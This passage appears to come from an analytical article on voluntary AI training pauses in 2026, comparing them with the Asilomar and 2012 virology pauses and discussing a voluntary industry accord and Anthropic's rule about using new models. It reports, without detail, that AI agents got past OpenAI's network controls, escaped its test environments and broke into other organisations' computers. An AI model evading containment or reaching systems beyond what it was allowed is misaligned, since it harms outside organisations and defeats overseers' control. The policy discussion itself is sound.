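The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which governments might later write into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or standard testing method.

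The accord does not require companies to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. Zuckerberg thought the layers of audit should give people more confidence. But the accord, like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, prescribes procedures rather than results, so an auditor may find that a company's controls work as intended even if they were designed to do too little.

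### Did restraint work?

The 2023 letter failed the first test, compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have carried out the pauses they announced in 2026, and no published account contradicts them. But training runs take place inside a company's data centres, so a breach would be much harder to notice than a virologist's published paper. Evaluators inside the company could check compliance if allowed to see training schedules and report their findings. Anthropic has already let METR examine internal data and interview staff about how fast its models are improving.

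The pauses may not have lasted long enough to serve their purpose. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August under new security requirements, and an agent bypassed its network controls 23 days later. The September pause was more thorough because OpenAI attacked its own defences before resuming, but it judged the results itself. The virologists of 2012 also decided for themselves when to end their pause, though they at least announced its end before they resumed.

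The pauses probably reduced the risk of another break-in while they lasted, and the monitoring should go on reducing it, though nobody can say by how much. The agents escaped OpenAI's test environments in September, which is reasonable evidence that training without the repairs would have been dangerous. Restricting Mythos Preview has the clearest mechanism for reducing harm, because each flaw a defender patched in time was one fewer for attackers to exploit.

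No lasting rule about when to pause has followed. Anthropic weakened the most detailed one, the accord does not contain one, and Amodei's proposals are not law. Anthropic has adopted a smaller rule. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. It wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

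### Where AI differs from biology and software

Only a few companies can train the most capable models, an advantage AI shares with molecular biology in 1974. But Berg and his colleagues were not selling the results of their research. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market listing 11 days before Amodei announced the delay, and it kept releasing products throughout the autumn. A pause of a few weeks that doesn't interrupt sales is much easier to accept than one that would stop them for a year.

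Software vendors also have large commercial interests, but they need to keep a flaw secret only until they have a patch. A restriction on a model that finds software flaws can likewise end once engineers have fixed the flaws. A restriction on a model that could help someone design a virus would have to last until health ministries had a defence, which might take far longer.

An unreleased model can also be useful to its developer, unlike a virus stored in a freezer. METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. A company that withholds a model from customers but uses it to build the next one may therefore be slowing its sales more than its research. According to Exame, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some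 unreleased models were more capable and harder to control than anything on sale, and that the public might never get some of them.

Keeping a model inside the company does not contain the danger if the model can act on outside systems. The AI equivalent of Asilomar's weakened bacteria would be a model that did no damage even if it escaped, but OpenAI's agents were able to break into other organisations' computers before their release. OpenAI's two pauses, which began in July and September, addressed this by stopping training, whereas a restriction on customers would have left the agents running.
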